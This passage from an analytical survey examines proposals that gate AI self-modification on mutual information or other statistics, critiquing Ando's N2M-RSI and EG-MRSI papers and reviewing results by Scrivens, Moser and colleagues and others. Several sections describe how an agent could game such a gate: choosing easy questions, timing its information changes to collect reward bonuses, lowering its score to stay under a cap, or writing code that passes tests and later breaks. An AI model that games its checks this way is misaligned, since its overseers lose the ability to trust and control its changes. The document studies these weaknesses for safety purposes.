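where α is the acceptable risk. With 999 questions and α at 5%, the model may answer up to 49 of them wrongly. The average risk on a new question is then at most 5%, provided that it comes from the same source as the others.

The guarantee holds whatever the score measures, so even a useless score would satisfy it, but the model would refuse more questions. The guarantee is also weaker than it may appear, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If the model answers only one question in five, a quarter of its answers could be wrong.

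### Results on ambiguous questions

Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared mutual information with five other measures of uncertainty. They trained a small network to predict errors from each measure and scored how well its predictions could be used to choose which questions to decline. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Many AmbigQA questions have several valid answers, while most TriviaQA questions have one. The table shows three measures for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns add information about which questions are ambiguous, either predicted by a model or taken from annotations.

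| Measure | AmbigQA | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, predicted ambiguity | TriviaQA, annotated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.014 | 0.204 | 0.569 | 0.197 |
| Entropy over distinct meanings | 0.421 | 0.641 | 0.761 | 0.671 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.483 | 0.738 | 0.771 | 0.725 |

Mutual information performed worst in the setting where it should have had an advantage. On TriviaQA, the predicted ambiguity helped a great deal, but the annotations didn't. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that graded predictions are more informative than yes-or-no labels. The ambiguity predictor takes uncertainty measures as input, so its predictions may also reflect how hard the questions are.

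Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Certainty* why ambiguity is a general problem for such measures. If a question has one right answer and a model's answers vary widely, the model can't be giving the right one a probability near 1. If there are several right answers, the same variation may be exactly correct. They prove that no function of the model's answer probabilities can tell these cases apart. The proof doesn't cover iterated prompting, which also uses how the probabilities change with the prompt. But in their experiments too, existing methods did little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

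*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later method that samples answers to several clarified versions of each question. The paper reports better results than existing methods, but the method needs many more samples.

### Which errors each use can tolerate

High mutual information counts against the model in both uses. In an unlearning audit, it suggests that the model has kept knowledge it should have lost, while between two answers it suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. A self-modification gate such as Ando's would instead allow a modification when mutual information is high.

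The dangerous error in an audit is an underestimate, which passes a model that still holds the data. Lower bounds such as InfoNCE tend to err in this direction. Even a failing score on the information difference index isn't conclusive, because the index subtracts one estimate from another. If the critic underestimates the information in the retrained model, the index can come out too high. Scaling the estimates for all three models by the same factor leaves the index unchanged, but the errors may differ between models, because an estimator's accuracy depends on the form of the data and unlearning changes the form of the activations.

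Abstention can tolerate much larger errors in the estimates. Halving or squaring every estimate would not change which questions the model answers once the cut-off had been reset, because only the order of the questions matters. Errors that change the order lead to more refusals, but the limit on wrong answers still holds as long as new questions resemble the marked ones. A developer can also check the error rate later by marking a sample of answers, while a failed deletion may go unnoticed until somebody extracts the data.

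## Proposals to let a system modify itself once mutual information passes a threshold

Ando published two papers in May 2025 that use a threshold Γ. Noise-to-Meaning Recursive Self-Improvement (N2M-RSI) treats passing Γ as a hazard that leads to unlimited growth, while Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (EG-MRSI) allows a system to modify itself once it passes Γ. EG-MRSI sets the threshold on mutual information and N2M-RSI sets it on a score for single messages, so a result about one Γ doesn't carry over to the other.

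### The N2M-RSI loop

The N2M-RSI agent has a context, C, which is everything it currently holds in memory. At each step:

1. The agent draws some noise, N, based on its own previous outputs.
2. An operator, Ψ, turns the noise and the context into a message, m, which Ando calls a "meaning".
3. An update rule, U, writes the message into the context.

As a formula,

C(t+1) = U( C(t), Ψ(N(t), C(t)) )

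A language model would do this if a program sampled a paragraph from it, added the paragraph to the prompt and sampled again.

According to Ando's Theorem 1, the context keeps changing if different noise always gives a different message and each step overwrites some fixed part of the context. The context can keep changing without growing, as in the paper's example of a one-bit memory that copies a random bit at every step.

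The result about growth uses a measure, Ω, of how much information a message contributes. It has to meet three conditions:

- Ω is never negative, and is zero only for a message that encodes no information.
- Two messages joined together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores.
- A small change to a message changes its score by at most a fixed multiple, L, of the size of the change.

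The paper's examples are compression gain, Fisher information and integrated information. Mutual information is not among them and would be a poor fit, because Ω scores a single message and mutual information can only be calculated over a population of messages.

### Compression gain and the one-bit catastrophe

Compression gain is the number of bits that a compressor saves on a message, or zero if it saves none. The compressor is LZ78, the Lempel–Ziv algorithm of 1978. It cuts a string into blocks, each an earlier block plus one new bit, and replaces each block with the new bit and a pointer to the earlier block. In Lemma 2, Ando claims that LZ78 shortens every non-empty string by at least one bit, and therefore that Γ can be set as low as 1.

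No lossless compressor can shorten every n-bit string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one. If every n-bit string got shorter, at least two would have the same compressed form, and nobody could tell which one to recover. For example, with n = 1, "0" and "1" would both become the empty string.

Lagarde and Perifel (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv*, illustrate LZ78 with the 14-bit string 00010110100001. The algorithm cuts it into seven blocks: 0, 00, 1, 01, 10, 100 and 001. The pointers take about 14 bits and the new bits take another 7, so the compressed string has about 21 bits and the gain is zero.

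Lemma 5 of the N2M-RSI paper states that compression gain meets all three conditions, with L = 1. Lagarde and Perifel's main result contradicts this by constructing strings that LZ78 compresses well until a single bit is added at the front, which changes where the blocks begin. For a string of a billion bits, the compressed size rises from at most 960,000 bits to at least 3,800,000. The extra bit therefore lowers the gain by more than 2.8 million, but Lemma 5 allows a change of at most 1. The longer string also has a smaller gain than the original, so the condition on joined messages fails too. Changing the compressor may not help, since *The k-bit Sensitivity of LZ77* (2026) describes later work that found similar jumps for the Burrows–Wheeler transform, another compression method.

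Even with a well-behaved compressor, the score would measure repetition, so an agent that repeated one word forever would score very well. Under LZ78, a million zeros have a gain of more than 980,000 bits, while a million random bits typically have a gain of about zero, although their entropy is maximal.

### Fisher information and integrated information

Ando uses Fisher information to measure how strongly a message would pull on the parameters of a model fitted to such messages. The measure, Ω, is the squared length of the gradient of the message's log-probability. The gradients of independent messages add up, but they cancel if they point in opposite directions, so joined messages can score less than the sum of their separate scores, contrary to the paper's conclusion. For example, if the model is a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean currently set at 0, the observations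 1 and −1 each score 1, but together they score 0.

Integrated information, Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness and measures how far a system's cause-and-effect structure exceeds that of its separate parts. Ando's lemma covers two subsystems that influence each other, and assumes that the cut used to calculate Φ always severs one of the links between them. Because the lemma is about joining systems, it doesn't establish anything about joining two messages.

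### The conclusion of Theorem 2 is mostly in its premises

None of these errors affects Theorem 2, the result about unbounded growth, because its proof never uses the three conditions. It uses two premises:

1. Whenever the size of the context exceeds Γ, the next message scores more than Γ.
2. Each update enlarges the context by at least δ times the message's score, where δ is a positive constant.

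Above Γ, every step therefore adds at least δΓ, and the context grows forever. With Γ = 10 and δ = 0.5, it grows by at least 500 in 100 steps. The argument is valid once the context is above Γ, but the premises leave little to prove, because they effectively assume that every message is large and that large messages enlarge the context. The proof also assumes that the context exceeds Γ at some point, which neither premise guarantees. It also uses Γ as a limit on both the context's size and a message's score, although these are different quantities.

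A trivial program that adds a random 20-digit number to a file at every step meets the premises of Theorem 2. Let Ω be the length of the message, which satisfies all three conditions, and set Γ = 10 and δ = 1. The file grows without limit, as the theorem predicts, but the program doesn't get better at anything. Ando calls the growing quantity "internal complexity" in the abstract, but the theorem is only about size.

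The same program is a counterexample to Theorem 4, which states that a context that starts at or below Γ stays there. The file starts empty and has 20 digits after one step. The proof does not account for a context just below Γ exceeding it in a single step. Starting an agent's context below Γ is therefore no protection, although the paper presents Γ as the boundary between bounded and unbounded behaviour.

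An extension to groups is similar in kind to Theorem 2. It states that when k agents share their messages, each agent's threshold falls by a factor of k(1+β), where β is an assumed bonus for combining messages.

### The N2M-RSI experiments and brakes

Ando reports verifying the theorems on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, by feeding its output back to it ten times. With random sampling, the context grew by about 22 tokens per round and reached 218. With greedy decoding, it levelled off at 9 tokens. The experiment measured only the length of the context, not Ω or Γ. A prompt will get longer if a program keeps adding text to it, so this growth is hardly evidence of self-improvement. The paper acknowledges that real models have a limited context window and treats the theorem as the limit for an infinite one. With a finite window, the context fills up, loses its oldest entries and fills up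 again.

An appendix contains a short simulation meant to reproduce the growth. Its threshold is 10, but each step replaces the context with a random 0 or 1. The context never exceeds 1, so the line of code that produces growth never runs.

The suggested brakes include caps on the context, outside limits on computing or novelty, human audits, and a switch to greedy decoding. Ando calls greedy decoding an "easily auditable kill-switch" because it breaks the assumption that different noise gives different messages, but the proof of Theorem 2 doesn't use that assumption. If the file-writing program added the same number every time, the file would grow just as fast. Greedy decoding did stop the growth in the Llama run, but that result was specific to the model and prompt, and an operator couldn't rely on it elsewhere.

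Ando acknowledges much of this, describing the work as a minimal model and repeating that its results hold under stated assumptions. Ando also leaves out implementation details for safety reasons and advises a safety review before anyone builds such a system.

### The EG-MRSI trigger

EG-MRSI turns the threshold into a rule for the agent. The agent has a hidden state, h, and a self-assessment made up of its confidence (c), predicted error (e) and novelty (n). These determine its internal drive:

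f = exp(exp(1.2c − 0.8e + 0.6n)) − 1

Ando lets the agent modify itself if two conditions hold:

1. The gradient of the drive, ε, is positive.
2. I(h;y) > Γ, where y is the true answer.

The paper presents this as a theorem, but the proof relies on the framework's own rule that a modification happens in these circumstances. That rule is a design decision, and the proof does not show that it is safe.

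The first condition seems to have no effect on the decision. The gradient has three entries, one each for c, e and n, and for the formula above it is always a positive number times (1.2, −0.8, 0.6). At the suggested starting values, c = 0.5, e = 1 and n = 0, it is about (2.2, −1.5, 1.1). If "positive" means that every entry is positive, the agent never modifies itself, because the entry for e is always negative. If it means that the vector's length is positive, the condition always holds. Ando states that the starting values satisfy the condition, which suggests the second reading. The decision then depends only on the mutual information.

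### The gate is a threshold on the loss

The agent can't compute I(h;y), so it monitors the lower bound that its own predictions provide:

I_pred = H(y) − cross-entropy

This choice lets the agent calculate the bound while running, without a separate estimator. If H(y) is known and the loss comes from enough fresh examples, the bound's error makes the gate too strict rather than too loose.

However, H(y) is a constant for a fixed set of questions, so I_pred > Γ is the same condition as

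cross-entropy < H(y) − Γ

The gate is a threshold on the model's ordinary loss, so information in h that the output layer ignores can't open it.

Ando illustrates the trigger with one toy run of a small network, lasting 150 steps with Γ = 0.1. The mutual information passes the threshold at around step 18, and self-modification stays active from then on. Ando doesn't give the unit of mutual information, the number of classes or the data, and doesn't report what the modifications changed or whether they helped.

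Suppose a test has ten equally common classes and Γ is measured in nats. H(y) is then 2.30 nats, so a threshold of 0.1 requires the loss to fall below 2.20. If the model always gives the right class the same probability, q, its loss is −ln q, and the gate opens when q exceeds 11.1%, compared with 10% for random guessing. If Γ were measured in bits, q would have to exceed 10.7%. The table shows the required probability for other thresholds.

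| Γ (nats) | Ten equally common classes | Two equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 55.3% |
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 82.4% |
| 1.0 | 27.2% | never opens |
| 2.0 | 73.9% | never opens |

A model could pass the lowest of these thresholds and be wrong every time. If it always gives the right class a probability of 11.2% and some wrong class 12%, greedy decoding picks the wrong class on every question, but the gate opens. The gate could also stay shut for a model that gets 90% of the questions right. If that model is nearly certain of those answers but gives the right class a probability of one in ten billion on the rest, its average loss is about 2.3 nats, so I_pred is roughly zero.

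A higher Γ would be a stricter test of the model. But EG-MRSI has no rule for choosing Γ, and the same value means very different things for different sets of questions.

### A lower bar for deeper changes

EG-MRSI allows changes of four depths: adjusting parameters, rewriting a module, replacing the learning rule and rebuilding the whole architecture. For changes to the learning algorithm, Ando sets a separate threshold,

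Γ_alg = Γ / (1 + ε)²

The paper describes this as a strengthened condition, but it is weaker for any positive ε. If ε is the length of the gradient at the suggested starting values, it is about 2.9, and a Γ of 0.1 gives a Γ_alg of only 0.0066. In the ten-class illustration, an agent could then rewrite its learning algorithm after giving the right class a probability of 10.07%. If the agent must also pass the ordinary Γ, the second threshold has no effect, because anything above Γ is also above Γ_alg. Under this formula, a more strongly driven agent needs less evidence before it can rewrite its learning algorithm.

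The low threshold matters more because the paper doesn't prove that every modification is an improvement. One of its lemmas states that each modification raises capability by at least γε, where γ is a positive constant. The proof assumes that capability is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it can't change faster than a certain rate as the hidden state changes. This assumption limits how large the gain can be but doesn't guarantee that there is one. For example, a capability that is the same in every state satisfies the assumption and never improves. Ando's theorems about growing capability and an ever-growing list of goals both rely on this lemma.

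EG-MRSI's formal model also covers a narrower kind of self-modification than its discussion describes. In the model, a modification turns one hidden state into another, and the functions that produce the drive, the self-assessment and the modification itself stay fixed. In the discussion, a modification may replace the learning algorithm, the optimizer or the format the agent uses for reasoning. The theorems don't cover an agent that has replaced the functions they treat as fixed. EG-MRSI doesn't limit how complex the rewritten agent may become either, although according to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), general learning guarantees still hold after self-modification only if that complexity is limited.

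### The agent earns reward for raising the information

EG-MRSI adds two information scores to the agent's reward. Meaning density is

MD = I(h;ŷ) / (K(h) + s)

where ŷ is the model's prediction, s is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Meaning-conversion efficiency is

MCE = [ I(hₜ₊₁;yₜ₊₁) − I(hₜ;yₜ) ] / (ΔS + s)

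where ΔS is the number of new bits of sensor data since the last step. The reward increases by 0.7 tanh(MD) + 1.0 tanh(MCE), and tanh keeps each term below its weight.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so Ando proposes using a compressor to get an upper bound. Because K(h) is in the denominator, this underestimates meaning density by an unknown amount that depends on the compressor. The score is also likely to be very small for a large model. A state of 4,096 16-bit activations takes up 65,536 bits. If it hardly compresses, and the output is one token from a vocabulary of 131,072, meaning density is at most about 0.0003. An agent could raise it substantially only by making h much simpler, and the highest-scoring state would hold little besides the answer. With greedy decoding, wrong answers also score as high as equally varied correct ones.

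Meaning-conversion efficiency (MCE) is easier to exploit. Suppose s is 0.01 and the information rises by 0.05 nats. If 1,000 new bits arrived in that step, the bonus is 0.00005. If no new data arrived, MCE is 5 and the bonus is almost at its maximum of 1. A fall of the same size brings an equally large penalty when there is no new data, but almost none when there is plenty. An agent could therefore let the information fall while data was arriving, raise it again when none was, and receive nearly the full bonus each time.

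These bonuses are large compared with the rest of the reward. The drive, f, is about 1.27 at the starting values, and the two information terms can add up to 1.7, while external rewards have a weight of 0.1. Ando describes the result as a "positive feedback loop", in which more information raises the reward and the drive, which leads to self-modification and ideally to more information. In this description, both scores rise with the information between the internal state and the predictions, although MCE uses the true answers. Ando intends the loop to produce open-ended learning. But the information also determines when the agent may modify itself, so the agent is rewarded for raising the quantity that is meant to restrain it.

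An EG-MRSI agent can easily do so because it generates its own goals and can therefore influence which questions it faces. Copying a random digit is trivial, but the task has ten equally common answers and a loss near zero, so I_pred is close to its maximum of 2.3 nats. The paper allows a goal only if it is expected to bring some gain in capability and an outside "utility oracle" doesn't rate it as harmful, but neither check requires the goal to be difficult.

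### Safeguards in Part I and in the later parts

According to the paper's abstract, an EG-MRSI agent can overwrite its own learning algorithm "under formally bounded risk". Safeguards in the first part of the planned series clip the drive's gradient at a level set during a warm-up period, filter goals through the utility oracle, penalise the agent for spreading misinformation or hoarding, and keep a running total called a "regulatory toll".

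These measures mostly limit the size of internal signals. Clipping the gradient doesn't limit the damage that a bad rewrite could do. Ando assumes an oracle without explaining how to build one, and the formula for the goal list never removes a goal. Ando also claims that the toll is unlikely to rise far above its starting value, but each step can only add to the toll, so if every step adds 0.01, it eventually exceeds any limit. The proof assumes that the expected total stays bounded, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

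Ando presents Part I as a theoretical foundation and leaves the more substantial safeguards to Part II. These include proofs that accompany each modification, a way to roll changes back, and an ethics module that evaluates actions and rewrites before they happen. Part III is to cover groups of agents, and Part IV computing and energy limits. It would therefore be unfair to judge the information threshold as the whole safety design. However, Part I itself claims that risk is bounded, and its theorems don't support that claim.

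### Thresholds without an information score

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a non-numerical threshold for self-improvement in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. They state that no single measure of a language model's complexity is available, so they define the threshold as a system's ability to form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of itself. They find no evidence that current models meet this standard. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

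In the experiments they review, most self-improvement loops level off quickly, which is very different from what N2M-RSI describes. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, stops improving after a few rounds, and models often make their answers worse when they revise without outside feedback. A context can therefore keep growing after performance has stopped improving.

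*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% check their changes against a target that a machine can verify, such as a test suite or an answer key. EG-MRSI's gate also needs an answer key, because it scores the agent's predictions against y, but it checks only predictions made before the change. With the same key, a developer could test the agent before and after a proposed change and keep the change only if the results improved.

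## Whether a threshold on a statistic can make self-modification safe

A developer who tests an agent before and after each change still has to choose a threshold for the score, which can be a floor or a cap. A floor lets the agent modify itself once its score is high enough, because it supposedly knows enough to proceed. A cap requires the developer to stop or add safeguards once the score gets too high, because the system might know enough to be dangerous. Ando's gate is a floor on mutual information, while the leading AI companies mostly use caps on other measures.

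### Floors need lower bounds and caps need upper bounds

Suppose a probe shows that a model's activations hold at least 0.3 bits of information about the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. This is enough to pass a floor of 0.2 bits, but it doesn't show that the model is under a cap of 0.5 bits, because a better probe might find 0.9. Showing that the model is under the cap would require an upper bound on I(h;y), and most estimators that come with a guarantee give only lower bounds.

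The mutual information I(h;y) can't exceed the entropy of the answers, H(y), which is 1 bit if "yes" and "no" are equally common. If no activation vector occurs twice, a sample alone can't guarantee that I(h;y) is any lower. The answers might be independent of the vectors, or a fixed rule might determine each answer from its vector in a way that looks random, as encryption does. The sample would look the same either way, but I(h;y) would be 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

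Sorting the activations into a few cells can lower the upper bound on their mutual information with the output, but the bound then applies only to the sorted activations, and by the data processing inequality the original ones may have more. I(h;y) may already equal H(y) before training, so even a network with random weights could exceed any cap below H(y).

Tests of dangerous abilities that don't use mutual information have the same problem. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with a prompt the testers didn't try. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI has announced that it cannot rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in one of its models.

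### Twenty checks and one wrong pass

Even a floor can pass an agent whose true score is below it, because every estimate has random error. Suppose an agent's true score is one standard error below Γ. If the errors are normally distributed, a single check wrongly passes the agent 16% of the time. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. One wrong pass may be enough to cause harm if nobody can undo the modification, or if the agent uses the modification to change the gate.

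The usual remedy is to require the estimate to exceed Γ by some margin. The table shows the margin that limits the chance of any wrong pass to 5%, even for an agent exactly at Γ. The last column shows how often a single check with that margin would pass a good agent, whose true score is three standard errors above Γ.

| Number of checks | Chance of a wrong pass with no margin (true score one standard error below Γ) | Margin needed, in standard errors | Good agent passes a check |
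|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.64 | 91% |
| 20 | 97% | 2.80 | 58% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.88 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 5.32 | 1% |

A larger test set reduces the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many examples. More examples also don't remove bias, which several estimators have. If an estimator overestimates by two standard errors, the agent in the example passes a single check 84% of the time instead of 16%. As the test set grows and the random error shrinks, this wrong pass becomes almost certain.

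If every check used the same questions, an unchanged agent would get the same score all 20 times, so the chance of a wrong pass would stay at 16%. But an agent that keeps seeing the same questions can learn the answers.

### Training on the score

These calculations assume that nobody chose the agent for its score. If a developer creates 20 equally good versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 1.9 standard errors too high on average. With 1,000 versions, it will average 3.2 standard errors too high. Testing the chosen version on fresh questions removes this error, but only if the developer doesn't go back and pick another version whenever the chosen one fails.

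Training is a more thorough form of selection, because each step moves the weights towards a higher score. The harm this does depends on the estimator. The loss on fresh questions gives a lower bound that can't exceed the true I(h;y) on average, however the agent was trained. The difference of two losses can exceed it, since the agent could raise the difference by making the model of y alone worse. An agent that chooses its own questions can also raise its score without biasing the estimate, by choosing easy ones.

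If the threshold is a cap, the agent or its developer would want a low score, which is easy to arrange when the score is a lower bound. A developer could have the model permute its answers, which gives it a very high loss and therefore a low score, and reverse the permutation later.

### A limit on gates that sort safe changes from unsafe ones

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what happens when a gate has to make such decisions forever. At step n, a system proposes a change to its own parameters. The gate accepts a proportion δₙ of unsafe changes and a proportion TPRₙ (the true positive rate) of safe ones. Scrivens wants two things at once:

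- The sum of all the δₙ is finite, so the total risk is limited.
- The sum of all the TPRₙ is infinite, so the system never stops accepting safe changes.

The gate sees only some features of each change, and the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap. To accept very few unsafe changes, it must accept only feature values that are rare among them. Because of the overlap, these values can't be common enough among safe changes to make up for it. In symbols,

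TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. Now let the risk shrink as a power of n, so that δₙ is at most c/n^p with p above 1. The total of the TPRₙ is then at most a constant times the sum of 1/n^(pβ), which is finite if pβ is above 1. With p = 2 and β = 3/4, for example, the sum is 2.6, however long the system runs. The gate accepts only a finite number of safe changes on average, and then effectively stops the system from changing.

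The theorem requires that the likelihood ratio between the two kinds of change not be too extreme, so that β can be large enough. It also assumes that their distributions stay the same over time, although Scrivens gives an extension for distributions that change. The argument fails for some ways of reducing risk, such as when δₙ shrinks as 1/(n ln² n). The total risk is then finite, and a good enough gate may meet both conditions. The result also may not apply when parameters take only discrete values or when safe and unsafe changes don't overlap.

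Scrivens calculates an exact ceiling on the sum of the TPRₙ for a limited number of steps. In one example, there are a million steps, the total risk is 1, and the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate then accepts one in a million unsafe changes and 0.0087% of safe ones, so the TPRₙ add up to about 87. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that proves changes safe, which corresponds to accepting half of all safe changes.

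The ceiling of 87 depends heavily on how far apart the curves are. The same formula gives the following values for a million steps:

| Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | Highest possible total of the TPRₙ |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 600,000 |

Scrivens reports distances of 0.059 to 0.091 in three physical control systems, where this kind of gate would be almost useless. With more informative features, such a gate could beat one that proves half of the safe changes to be safe. Its practical value therefore depends on how well the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones.

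### The mutual information that matters to a gate

Scrivens also gives a bound that uses mutual information:

ΣTPRₙ ≤ Σδₙ + √(2·N·I₀)

Here N is the number of steps and I₀ is the total mutual information, in nats, between the gate's decisions and whether the changes are safe. In the million-step example, if half of the proposals are safe, I₀ is 28 nats and the bound is 7,463. This is 86 times the exact ceiling, so the bound is loose.

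Ando's gate measures I(h;y), the information activations carry about correct answers, but a safety gate needs I₀, the information its decisions carry about safety. If a gate decides only by a knowledge score, its decisions can't carry more information about safety than the score does. If the score is unrelated to whether a change is safe, I₀ is zero and the sum of the TPRₙ can't exceed the total risk. Such a gate would accept safe and unsafe changes at the same rate, however accurately it measured I(h;y).

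A knowledge score may carry some information about safety, since an agent that understands its task will probably make fewer mistakes. But a capable agent with harmful goals would score well too. Nobody seems to have measured how well I(h;y) separates safe modifications from unsafe ones.

### Verification and the GPT-2 test

Scrivens proposes replacing the classifier with a proof. Suppose the current system has a safety margin m, such as a robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, and a change of size s can alter its behaviour by at most L times s. Any change smaller than

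r = m / L

is then safe. The gate accepts a change if the new parameters lie within a ball of radius r around the original ones. It never accepts an unsafe change, provided that L is correct and the system operates only in the situations for which someone measured m.

This works because distance from a proven starting point separates some safe changes from all unsafe ones. A classifier with that distance as its feature would be the same gate. The proof therefore avoids Scrivens's theorem by removing the overlap in the features. This makes the contrast between classifiers and verifiers less fundamental than the paper suggests.

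The ball also limits what the system can become, because however many changes it accepts, it can never get further than r from where it started. Before it could go further, someone would have to verify a new centre with its own margin. Scrivens describes a companion paper that chains balls together in this way.

The test on a language model used GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens added 147,456 trainable parameters and fine-tuned them for 30 steps. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, which is e raised to its average loss per token in nats, stayed below twice the 16.3 measured after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and the gate's true positive rate was 35%.

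This is weak evidence that the method would work for real self-modification. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it behaves safely, and the changes were random rather than attempts at improvement. Scrivens estimated L from sample changes and multiplied the estimate by five for safety. With L = 0.168 and a margin of 16.31, the formula gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. Within that smaller radius, perplexity rose by no more than 0.05, so the accepted changes hardly affected the model. Eight of 100 changes outside the ball were unsafe. Unless all eight were larger than 97, the estimate of L was too low for changes outside the ball.

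Scrivens also reports guarantees that don't rely on an estimated L, but only for up to 17,408 parameters.

### A validation margin and a limit on capacity

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when an agent that keeps changing how it learns can still learn reliably. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. They prove that the usual learning guarantees still hold under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the agent could turn itself into.

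In one example, a learner classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. If the training data contains 20 different numbers, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Each increase in degree may look like progress on the training data, but the learner ends up memorising that data.

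Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions:

1. The change must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least a margin, τ.
2. The capacity of the new family of predictors must stay below a limit, K(m), where m is the number of training examples.

The margin protects against accepting a change that looks better on the validation data only by chance. With 10,000 fresh validation examples, for instance, a change that doesn't reduce the true error rate has at most a 1% chance of appearing to reduce it by 3 percentage points. Keeping the total chance to 1% over a million proposals would take a margin of about 6 points, if none of the proposals depended on the validation data. When an agent does adapt its proposals to that data, the capacity limit matters because it restricts the number of ways to fit the data by chance.

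This gate has an advantage over EG-MRSI's because it tests the changed agent, not just the agent that proposes the change. With suitable settings, every accepted change reduces the true error with high probability. But the guarantee covers only average error, so a change that makes an agent more dangerous would pass if it also made the agent more accurate.

The assumptions are also demanding. Training and validation examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, but an agent that modifies itself may change the situations it meets. The capacity limit must cover all the families the agent could reach, taken together, because an agent that can reach unlimited families of one predictor each could still end up with any predictor. A limit strict enough to give useful guarantees might also rule out the many neural networks that generalise well despite having enough capacity to memorise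 their training data.

### Candidates that run the gate on themselves

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a computer program and let the gate examine the program's entire code instead of a statistic. The gate must always reach a decision. It is "sound" if it accepts only real improvements and "complete" if it accepts all of them. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both sound and complete for every possible program.

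The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current agent scores 0, and the proposed replacement works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

The program is no better than the current agent if the gate accepts it and an improvement if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, as this one does.

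Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that only have to find one improvement among the proposals, and to gates that use randomness. If a randomized gate were right at least two times in three, simulating every possible sequence of its coin flips would give a gate that is always right. They also had the main theorems checked in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The paper acknowledges that its basic result is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result on what computers can't decide about programs. The paper's result doesn't rule out safe gates. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a conservative gate may accept many useful changes and no bad ones, though it will miss some improvements. The proof relies on a candidate that can run the gate, so it is most relevant to agents that know how their developers will test them.

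The problem becomes decidable if time and the number of proposals are limited. If a program scores 1 only when it outputs 1 within T steps, the gate can run every candidate for T steps and pick one that scores higher. A candidate that ran this gate on itself would run out of time, because the gate needs at least T steps to test it.

This restores the guarantee only for the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while the true score falls. A coding agent could fail similarly if its developers tested each version for an hour and each new version wrote code that worked during the test but broke more often afterwards. A mutual information score on a fixed set of questions has the same weakness, because it does not limit what the agent does outside those questions.

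### The thresholds that developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research. Both companies define these thresholds mostly by the effect of AI on research rather than by what a model contains.

| Company and threshold | What has to happen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
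| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, replacement | A model could stand in for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | More monitoring, security work and alignment testing |
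| Anthropic, pace | A year brings as much progress as two years at the earlier pace, and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase | The same |

OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework doesn't define a "generational" improvement or say how many months "several" means. The post proposes a halt when models can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two months. An independent body would do the measuring.

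Anthropic's current policy (2026) dates from July 2026. An earlier revision clarified that the pace threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators on November 10 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A forecast can give an earlier warning than a benchmark trend, but outsiders can't easily check it.

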